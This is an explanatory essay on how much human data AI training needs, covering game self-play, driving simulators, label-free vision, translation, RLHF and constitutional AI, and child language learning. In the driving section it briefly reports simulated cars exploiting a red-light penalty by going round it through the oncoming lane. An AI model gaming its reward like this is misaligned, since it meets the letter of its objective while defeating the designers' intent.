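StarCraft II is a harder game to learn without human examples. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and they see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind (2019) reported that its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. But AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. During later training it also received summaries of strategies sampled from those games, such as the order in which a player had constructed buildings.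 Agents trained without the human data were far weaker.

In self-play one of the copies normally wins, so the learner keeps receiving rewards. But some strategies lose until the learner gets a long series of steps right. A learner relying on trial and error tends to abandon them early in favour of crude ones that work at once. Human games let it see where the longer strategies lead.

AlphaStar's dependence on human games is good evidence that one training method needed them in 2019, but much weaker evidence that every method would. Dota 2 is another long real-time game in which players see only part of the map. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the games in which self-play has produced superhuman agents without human data. OpenAI did give its Dota 2 agents extra rewards for intermediate achievements.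 People chose these rewards, so the agents received some human knowledge of the game, but no examples of human play.

Two Minecraft projects show the same substitution more clearly. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron one, and then dig deep underground. A learner pressing keys at random will almost never complete all these steps.

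In *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft using online videos, which do not show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their keyboards and mice, then used the recordings to train a network to infer keypresses from footage. It applied this network to about 70,000 hours of online video, trained a second network to imitate the players using the inferred keypresses, and improved that second network with RL. The final agent could find diamonds and sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, while the same RL procedure made almost no progress from a random start.

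DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. It is trained to predict what will happen after each action and then practises inside its own predictions, so it learns more from each minute of real play. Its success refutes the claim that an agent must imitate people to reach diamonds. The agent still had some human guidance, because it received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way, and the list in effect gave it a route chosen by someone who knew the game. The task was also easier in some respects, because DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action and break blocks faster than normal, whereas OpenAI's agent had to drag items with a mouse as people do.

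In both games, human examples helped the learner find behaviour that would have earned a high reward even if the learner had found it by chance. The examples reduced the amount of searching needed, so a better method of exploration, a more detailed reward or more computing might replace them.

### Conventions that self-play cannot discover

Coordinating with people can raise a different problem, which more exploration does not solve. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, some strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. A program that finds this strategy by self-play needs no information about its opponent's habits, because an opponent cannot gain by playing unusually.

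No such guarantee exists when players have to match one another. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Copies of a program that practise together will settle on one side, which depends on the random start of training, so the program has an even chance of choosing the wrong side for any particular country. With ten independent conventions like this, the chance of matching them all by luck is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or less than one in a thousand.

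This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the thought experiments about language and causes. A country where people drive on the left and one where they drive on the right can have identical roads, cars and rewards. Self-play then produces the same experience in both, so no amount of it can reveal which country the program is in. To learn arbitrary conventions, a program therefore needs some information about people, even in principle. But ten yes-or-no conventions contain only ten bits of information, which written rules could supply instead of demonstrations.

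Training without human examples gave different results in two versions of the board game Diplomacy. In the full game, seven players control European powers, write their orders in secret and depend on one another's support, so a player's success depends heavily on what the others expect. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained agents by self-play alone on versions without conversation. Their agent became superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum variant. In the full game, their agent learned a way of playing that was incompatible with how agents trained on human games played. The researchers took this as evidence that the game has several stable ways of playing and that self-play does not necessarily find the one people use.

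They later fixed the problem with human-regularised training, in which the agent still learns by self-play but is penalised for straying too far from a model of human play. Two agents trained this way played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Human data helped the agents win as well as coordinate, because winning the seven-player game depends on coordination.

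Overcooked seemed at first to be another such case. In this video game, two cooks share a small kitchen and must make and deliver soups without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained a new agent with that model as its partner. The new agent worked better with people, so the paper argued for using human data.

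In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained a cooperative agent without human examples. They first trained self-play agents from different random starts and saved copies of each at several stages, from beginner to expert. They then trained one more agent to cooperate with all the saved copies. When paired with unfamiliar programs or with people, it outscored an agent that had practised with an imitation of human players. People also preferred it as a partner.

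The Overcooked result refutes the general claim that cooperating with people requires human data. It is consistent with the argument about keeping left or right, because the agent gets the missing information from its partner during the game. The agent has practised with many kinds of partner, so it can observe how the current one moves and adjust. This works in Overcooked because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, whereas a driver who has to learn from oncoming traffic which side of the road to use may crash first.

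### Self-taught drivers

Driving has elements of both problems. A car has to reach its destination without hitting anything, which a simulator can check, but it also has to fit in with the habits of other road users. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe a common view in the field that recorded driving "will play a key role" in training. This is weaker than claiming that recorded driving is required, but their results still surprised people who held that view.

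The Gigaflow simulator puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by copies of one network. Each has its own destination and mixture of rewards, so some drive cautiously and a few will run a red light. No agent can see another's destination or rewards, so each has to cope with unpredictable neighbours, much as in the Overcooked experiment. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would have cost under $8,000.

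The resulting driver outperformed the best previous systems on three standard simulated benchmarks, although it had trained on none of them and had never seen human driving. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In a simulation full of copies of itself with cautious settings, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

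None of these tests involved a live human driver. In the two benchmarks based on recordings of real traffic, a standard formula controlled how the other cars sped up and braked. The figure of 17.5 years measures how well the program coordinates with itself, which self-play should be expected to produce. In a separate test of how closely simulated traffic resembled recorded traffic, Gigaflow scored 0.62 out of 1. This beat several systems trained to imitate people, though others have scored above 0.75 on later versions of the test.

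Gigaflow's driver was also given some of the rules of the road. Its rewards favoured staying in lane and facing the correct way, and penalised running red lights and stop signs. The map marked which way each lane ran, so the driver never had to guess which side of the road to use. This probably explains how a program trained without human examples could handle benchmark recordings from both countries that drive on the left and countries that drive on the right.

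Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show that a system may not learn a convention that its reward leaves out. They trained a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with no reward for yielding at the line where a side road joins a main road. They then staged 63 encounters in which two cars would collide unless one gave way. There were no collisions, so the cars had learned to give way to each other. But the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in 41%, although the traffic code requires the side-road car to yield every time. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter.

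Other human-like habits did appear without a specific reward. In 127 of 128 trials, a car that started in the wrong lane for a turn moved to the correct lane first. The networks may have learned this but not who has priority because turning across another lane is dangerous whatever the local customs, while it matters little which of two cars gives way as long as both expect the same one to do it. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and drove worse on both benchmarks the two studies share, so some of their failures may come from insufficient training. But it is not obvious that more training would teach them who has priority.

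### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to correct such habits. Their reward was as simple as they could make it: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. With only this reward, they argue, self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but alien to people. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then trained a new driver by self-play, for the equivalent of about 63 years, while minimising

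*L*<sub>RL</sub> + λ*D*(τ ‖ π).

Here *L*<sub>RL</sub> is the ordinary RL objective, τ gives the imitator's probability for each action, π gives the new driver's, and *D* measures how far π departs from τ. λ sets the weight of the penalty for that departure. The penalty is large when π gives almost no probability to an action that is likely under τ.

The researchers tested the drivers among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. The driver trained purely by self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training lowered the rate to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on 52 days of human driving, about 2,500 times as much, caused collisions in 1.6%. Human data also made the collisions less severe. A sudden change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour occurred in 23.3% of the collisions caused by the pure self-play driver, compared with 2.0%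 for a driver trained with human data. The self-play driver also finished its journeys sooner, in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the driver trained with human data.

Thirty minutes of human data improved behaviour around other cars but not overall competence. Leaving the road became more common, rising from 0.6% to 1.4% of scenarios, so the share of journeys completed without any accident hardly changed, at 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with it. Ten minutes of human data was too little, and the overall success rate fell to 94.1%.

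The replayed cars could not react to the driver, so one might run into the back of the driver's car when it stopped. Cornelisse and colleagues excluded such cases by counting only collisions that the driver had caused, but they acknowledge that performance among replayed cars may not carry over to real roads. Even their "pure" self-play contained an indirect human signal, because the starting positions and destinations came from recorded human journeys.

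The evidence from driving only partly supports the idea that winning needs no human examples while coordinating with people needs some. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a direct counterexample to the second half. It trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play, without using recorded journeys even as starting points, and scored 0.721 on a 2024 version of the realism test. *SPACeR* (2025) scored 0.717. It keeps self-play close to a large model of human driving because drivers that only maximise reward may fail to coordinate with people. A pure imitation system still did best, at 0.752.

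Chang and colleagues replaced the examples with more detailed rewards. Pedestrians got a reward for behaviour such as keeping to pavements and crossings, and cyclists for riding near the kerb. When every road user had the same rewards and the same physical model of movement, the score fell to 0.686, a much larger drop than the difference between this system and *SPACeR*. Chang and colleagues expect that conventions missing from the rewards, such as the finer points of right of way, may not emerge.

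More accurately, the need for human information depends on whether the reward, together with what the system can observe, determines the behaviour people expect. It does in Go, and it very nearly does in Overcooked once the agent has learned to adapt to its partner. It does not in seven-player Diplomacy, or in driving where a priority rule is unmarked, so the missing information has to come from people in some form. StarCraft doesn't fit this pattern, because DeepMind used human games there to make a winning strategy easier to find.

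### What the rules and the simulator supply

Every system here that learned without human examples had an easy source of experience instead. AlphaGo Zero could look ahead without error because the rules of Go fully determine the result of each move. Gigaflow's cars could crash millions of times and start again. The simulator also gave them the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) removes part of this help by training drivers on simulated camera images, but people still had to build the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about physical cars. Roboticists have studied more closely how well such training carries over to machines in the real world.

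*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving system to an unfamiliar city through self-play on that city's map, in place of recordings of people driving there. This works to the extent that the new city differs from the old one in its streets rather than in local driving habits.

People who leave out human examples often have to put the same knowledge into the reward, which can be harder. Cornelisse and colleagues counted nine separately adjusted reward terms in Gigaflow. In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a line in their own lane on a red light, and some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. The researchers could fix that with a better penalty, but they had not found a general way to compute whether a car had properly given way, so they could not add a reward for it. They suggested using human driving data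 instead. When a convention is easy to recognise but hard to define, providing half an hour of examples may be easier than writing a rule, even where a rule would in principle be enough.

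## Experiments without human labels in vision, translation and instruction-following

A Go program can grade its own play because the rules determine who has won, but people have to judge whether a photograph shows a terrier, whether a translation is faithful or whether an answer is helpful. Researchers in these fields therefore had more reason than game programmers to think that human labels would be hard to replace.

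### Why vision relied on ImageNet labels

In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's labels, outperformed every earlier method in the ImageNet competition. Researchers soon found that features learned this way were useful for other tasks. Someone with a few thousand labelled X-rays could start with a network that already recognised ImageNet's thousand categories and train it a little further on the X-rays. In 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues) still called this kind of pretraining standard practice in computer vision.

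Label-free methods had long produced disappointing results. In 2015, Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to guess where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another (*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*). The task requires some knowledge of objects, for example that a cat's ears are above its eyes. Other researchers had networks add colour to grey photographs. The results kept getting closer to those of labelled training, and one researcher had bet a gelato that label-free training would overtake it, but *Scaling and Benchmarking Self Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reported that this hope "remains unfulfilled".

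Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture, normally started from a network trained on ImageNet's labeled images. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2019) found that detectors starting from random values did just as well if they trained for longer, so for this task ImageNet's labels had only been saving time. The experiment did not remove all human labels, because the detectors still learned from boxes that people had drawn.

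### Learning from pictures alone

Label-free features overtook labelled ones on some tasks at the end of 2019, through contrastive learning. This is the approach described earlier, in which a network learns to match two altered versions of one photograph. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained a network to minimise

−log [ exp(*q*·*k*₊/τ) / Σ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/τ) ].

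Here *q* and *k*₊ are the network's outputs for two versions of the same photograph. The sum covers *k*₊ and the outputs for many other photographs. The product *q*·*k* is large when two outputs are similar, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is therefore small only when *q* resembles *k*₊ more than the other outputs. The method, MoCo, kept 65,536 earlier outputs in memory for comparison. A slowly changing copy of the network produced them, so old and new outputs remained comparable.

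MoCo's features, learned without labels, beat features learned from ImageNet labels on seven tests of finding and outlining objects. But labels were still far better for classifying images. A linear classifier using MoCo's features scored 60.6% on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for the same network trained on labels.

Meta's DINO series uses self-distillation, which does not need other photographs for comparison. A "student" network is given a small crop of a photograph and learns to reproduce the output that a "teacher" network gives for a larger crop. The teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student, so it brings in no outside knowledge. The two networks could agree by giving the same output for every picture, which DINOv3 avoids by making the teacher's outputs spread evenly over a large set of possible values. The student also learns to predict the teacher's features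 for parts of the picture that are hidden from it.

Siméoni and colleagues found that during long training runs without labels, their largest network kept improving at naming objects but got worse at outlining them after about 200,000 steps. They fixed this by adding a penalty that kept the similarities between patches of a picture close to those in an earlier copy of the same network. The score on ADE20k, a standard test of outlining objects, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The fix required no labels, although the decline might have looked like a limit of learning without them. This illustrates why a model's failure without a training signal is weak evidence that the missing signal caused the failure.

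In August 2025 DINOv3 came close to the best models trained with labels, even at naming objects. A linear classifier on its frozen features reached 88.4% on ImageNet. A network three times as large, trained on billions of labelled images, had scored 89.5% in a slightly different test. DINOv3 also did well on some specialised images. In *DinoDental* (2026), it scored 78.66 at outlining tooth decay in dental images, while the best network pretrained with labels scored 79.15.

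Even without labels, people still influenced training indirectly by choosing the images. *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) notes that training on unselected images had produced worse features, and selection still helped DINOv3. Good visual features therefore do not require labels, but nobody has shown that the best ones can be learned without human selection.

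### Do networks need captions to understand pictures?

Captions then became a candidate for the necessary signal. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network processes the pictures and another processes the text. CLIP learns to match each picture to its text within a batch of 32,768 pairs. It uses much the same formula as MoCo, with the text replacing the second version of the picture. Training by matching was much more efficient than training by predicting the exact words of each caption.

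To classify a photograph, a user supplies the names of the possible categories, and CLIP chooses the name whose output is closest to the photograph's. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training photographs. A 2017 system that also learned from text had reached 11.5%. CLIP replaced human labels with captions that people had written, and Radford and colleagues described the method as learning from natural-language supervision.

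Developers of chatbots that answer questions about pictures widely adopted networks like CLIP, because networks trained on pictures alone did worse at this task. According to Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, people often attributed the gap to the meaning that captions supply. But the two kinds of network had usually trained on different pictures. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same two billion web images, using the captions for one and leaving them out for the other. They then connected each frozen network to the same language model, trained the language model to answer questions about pictures, and tested it on 16 benchmarks. The average scores were as follows:

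| Size of vision network (billions of adjustable values) | Without captions | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 | 53.9 | 53.0 |

The 0.9-point lead at the largest size is too small to mean much. On one of the 16 benchmarks, the captioned networks with two and three billion parameters scored 20.1 and 11.8, a difference large enough to move the average by half a point. The trend is better evidence, since the networks without captions improved with each increase in size while the captioned ones hardly changed. When the largest caption-free network was trained on the images four times instead of once, its score rose to 55.2. Captions therefore seem to make up for small size and to add little to a large network.

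The caption-free networks were weakest at reading text and charts. Fan and colleagues suspected that these networks learned to read from signs, labels and diagrams in the pictures. To test this, they used another model to pick out the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, and trained a two-billion-parameter caption-free network on those alone, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. It scored 40.4 on text and charts, compared with 26.8 for the caption-free network of the same size trained on all the images and 36.1 for the captioned one.

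Writing visible in the images is an indirect signal from language, because people often put words next to the things they describe. Captions may also have had an indirect effect. The images came from MetaCLIP, a collection built by following CLIP's procedure, and CLIP's developers had searched for pictures whose text contained one of 500,000 terms. The system also used language after pretraining, when the language model learned to interpret the frozen features. The experiment refutes the claim that a vision network must train on captions to be useful for answering questions, but it does not show that a system can reach this level without any information from language.

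A network trained only on pictures may learn to separate terriers from other dogs well, but it cannot pick out "a terrier" by name without also learning from text. After training DINOv3 on images, Siméoni and colleagues gave it this ability by training a text network to match captions to its frozen visual features.

### Translation without translated sentences

Translation systems traditionally learned from millions of sentences paired with human translations. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, instead used separate collections of text in each language. Their best system for translating English into French worked roughly like this:

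1. A program represents each word as a point, placing words that occur in similar contexts close together. The resulting patterns are alike in related languages, so the program can rotate one onto the other and read off a rough dictionary.
2. A model of French, trained only on French text, helps choose the most fluent of the possible translations. A model of English does the same for English.
3. The system translates real French sentences into poor English, then learns to recover the original French from that English. It does the same in the other direction and repeats the process with the improved translations.

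The third step works because the system always learns to produce sentences that people wrote, even though its input is faulty. The system scored 28.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Systems trained on sentence pairs were scoring above 40 on the same test.

This showed that translation without sentence pairs is possible, at least between two related languages, but accuracy suffered. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) tested the method on ten translation tasks and found that it did badly when the languages were very different or the two collections covered different subjects. In every task, a system trained on just 50,000 sentence pairs did better. Bender and Koller had accepted that sufficiently accurate translation without sentence pairs would seem to contradict their argument about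 meaning, but these results show that the unsupervised systems fell short of that accuracy.

PaLM, a language model that then seemed to solve the problem, had more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its training text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster found these pairs by tagging the language of each word, picking out passages in two languages, and using a separate model to match sentences with the same meaning. Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated pair, but the training text was so large that this amounted to over a million pairs for each of the most common languages.

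To test the quality of this accidental material, Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs. It scored 37.3 BLEU, almost as high as the 38.1 they got from the same number of pairs in a standard translation collection. Many of the pairs in PaLM's text also had labels such as "French:", the format researchers used to request translations from language models. Labels in the target language, such as "Français:", were common too, and using them in requests greatly improved PaLM's translations out of English.

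Briakou and colleagues then removed the translations and trained smaller versions of PaLM. They replaced the passages containing translations, about 0.5% of the training material, with passages that mixed two languages without translating. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

| Model and test | All text | Translations removed |
|---|---|---|
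| 1 billion values, no examples in the request | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion values, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion values, no examples in the request | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion values, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Here too, the larger model depended less on the explicit human signal. Without examples, it lost less than a tenth of its score, while the smaller model lost more than half. A model with eight billion parameters, trained on text filtered to leave only English, still scored 17.3 without examples, though it could translate only from languages that use the Latin alphabet.

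These figures probably understate how much the models relied on translations. The filters looked for whole sentences, so they would have missed a glossary or a foreign word explained in passing, and Briakou and colleagues acknowledge that some bilingual text got through. The larger model therefore scored 22.2 with some translations still in its training data. The 2018 experiments are cleaner evidence that sentence pairs are unnecessary in principle. The PaLM experiment shows that a very small amount of translated text, scattered through ordinary text, can provide much of the benefit of a purpose-built collection.

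### From human ratings to written principles

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned a base model, which merely continues text, into an assistant in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote suitable answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. A second model, called a reward model, learned to give each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*) by minimising

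−log σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))

for pairs in which people preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂. The function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer *y*₁. Finally, RL trained the assistant to give answers with high scores. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was over a hundred times smaller.

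Later experiments used far fewer human labels. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no rankings or RL. Its answers matched or beat those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65% of comparisons, but those of the stronger GPT-4 in only 43%. As with images, a small number of examples seems to have drawn out abilities the model already had.

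Anthropic replaced many of the human rankings with AI judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to a short list of written principles, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and its choices trained the reward model. People supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness but no labels for harmlessness. The model that rewrote its answers had already learned from human preferences, so some of the human signal that the method removed still reached training through that model.

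*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model trained on neither 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. AI rankings could therefore replace human rankings almost entirely for this task, although the AI judge had itself learned from human writing and instructions.

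Developers have since moved more of the human input into written standards. For *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of the company's safety policies and had another model grade their answers against those policies. People wrote the policies but not the example answers. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model partly by having it rank its own answers against written criteria, after using collections of preferences to teach it to judge.

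Reward models also remain in use. Lockwood reports in notes on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's 2026 model, that the company built the reward model by further training its own base model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that the reward treats both unsafe answers and needless refusals as defects, weighted by how much harm they could do. Someone still has to decide which refusals are needless. Verifiable rewards avoid that judgement when a program can check the answer. For other tasks, expert graders may become scarce.

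A model can learn to follow instructions without people ranking its answers, but it still needs information about what people want. A page of principles can supply much of that information because the model can already interpret words like "harmful" after training on so much human writing. Similarly, in the driving experiments, a small amount of human data corrected habits that self-play could not.

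### LeCun's cake

In December 2016, when most successful systems still learned from labels, Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, ranked training signals in a conference speech. "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning," he said, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). He called supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".

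LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, estimated that a reward gives a learner a few bits of information for some examples and a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits. Predicting missing parts of the input, such as the next frames of a video, gives millions, though he called these bits unreliable. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who calculated that because the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections and a life lasts about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, learning would need about 10<sup>5</sup> constraints per second, which only the senses provide. LeCun concluded that predicting labels "is not enough", and neither is predicting future reward. This was a requirement claim, because it made predicting raw data necessary for common sense.

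LeCun's forecast about self-supervised learning was very good. In the abstract of his NeurIPS speech, *Predictive Learning*, he named learning from raw images, video and text as the challenge of the next several years, and pretraining on raw text became the foundation of modern language models. InstructGPT's training roughly matched the proportions in his cake analogy, with hundreds of billions of words of pretraining followed by about 13,000 demonstrations and a short period of RL. He was less accurate about the method. His slides emphasised video prediction and adversarial training, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The first great success came from predicting the next word, and DINOv3 learns by predicting features instead of pixels.

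Supporters of RL objected to the cherry comparison at the time. DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley used the picture in a 2017 talk to introduce a method that gets more signal from each attempt. When a robot misses its target, the method treats the place it reached as if that had been the goal, so failed attempts also provide useful examples.

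LeCun was right that a reward usually carries little information, but this was a poor guide to how much RL could add. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* still credits the shift from pretraining to RL with dramatic improvements in mathematics and software engineering. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes long "log-linear" gains from RL, meaning that multiplying the training effort by a given factor produced the same improvement each time. A pass or fail on a programming task is at most one bit, but a model can use that bit to learn which of the many approaches it already knows will work.

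RL, the cherry in the cake analogy, no longer uses only a little computing either. The marketing firm Digital Applied reports that the software company Cursor used more computing to train its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining than was used to pretrain the base model, largely because it scaled up RL. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* acknowledges that RL may now use more computing than the analogy suggests for systems that act as agents, but keeps the overall comparison.

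RL still depends heavily on pretraining. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing the base model's pretraining loss, its error at predicting text, improved the results of later RL. *RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused* (2026) argues that developers should use RL to adjust pretrained models, not as the default way to create abilities from scratch. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch through self-play, but LeCun had already accepted in his slides that RL works in games.

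## What language models learned from text alone about grammar, meaning and objects

A model trained only to predict the next word has no senses and no built-in rules of grammar. Researchers can therefore use it to test the old claims that grammar requires innate rules and that meaning requires a body, and LeCun's more specific claim that text would never teach a model how ordinary objects behave.

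### Chomsky's argument about grammar

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from the premise that the sentences a child hears fit more than one set of grammatical rules. His usual example is two rules for forming questions. One moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "can", and the other moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. From "The man who can sing will leave", the first rule gives "Can the man who sing will leave?" and the second gives "Will the man who can sing leave?" A child needs sentences of this kind to tell the rules apart, and adults rarely say them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults address to children, and reports 0.22% in its own collection. Yet in a 1987 experiment, children from the age of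 about four and a half consistently used the second rule.

Children each hear a different, limited sample of sentences that fits many possible rules, but they all arrive at the same rule. A learner with no preference among the rules could not do this so reliably. Chomsky concludes that children are born with preferences specific to language. His argument concerns ordinary speech, so it does not rely on Gold's theorem, which concerns texts chosen to mislead the learner.

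Chomsky's argument also rests on more than the example of how children learn to form questions. When critics argued that children do hear the deciding questions, Chomsky and his colleagues replied in 2011 that the example was meant to explain the argument to the public, according to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024). In one of many other examples, English speakers can shorten "When do you want to laugh?" to "When do you wanna laugh?", but they do not shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" when they are asking who should do the laughing. Nobody tells children this, yet by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do. A good reply to Chomsky has to cover all these cases and explain why children so rarely make mistakes.

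### Two readings of the same models

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. Kodner and colleagues quote him as saying that the models succeed although their architecture is "relatively unconstrained". He is right that they refute the claim that grammar is unlearnable in principle without innate rules. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues built a test called PoSH-Bench from four of the constructions that Chomsky's supporters cite most often, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got over 90% right in every category.

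That model had far more text than any child hears, however, so its success leaves Chomsky's argument about children mostly untouched.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, used neural networks to support Chomsky. They reasoned that if a network without innate grammar fails to learn a pattern from roughly as many sentences as a child hears, the child's input may really be too poor to teach it. They tested sentences like "Which report did you file without reading?", where "report" is the object of both verbs. Networks trained on about as much text as a child hears did not learn the pattern. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the networks scored barely above chance when trained on 10 million words of recorded family conversation.

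A failure like this could mean that the network was too small. Lan and colleagues therefore added artificial examples of the construction to the training text, and one of the networks improved considerably. That network could represent the pattern, so it had probably failed earlier because the original training text gave it too little evidence. They called this conclusion tentative, and a better learner might still find evidence in the original text that this network missed.

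### Training on a child's supply of words

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. One track has a limit of 100 million words and another has a limit of 10 million. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%.

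GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has the best result in Bazin and colleagues' review, scoring 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Ten times as much text therefore closed only about half of the remaining gap to human performance. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track in 2025 beat GPT-BERT's average on language tasks.

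The 2026 round added Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by May the best scores on the grammar tests for English, Dutch and Chinese were between 78% and 82%. In September, ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). These scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81%, but the rules had become stricter since 2024, when entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. Charpentier and colleagues note that more repetition had improved the scores.

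The number of words is fairly close to what a child hears. Estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five range from 6 million to 60 million, so the smaller track is near the low end and the larger one is above the high end. But competitors may go through the text ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defend this repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. Much of the text is also unlike what children hear. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children.

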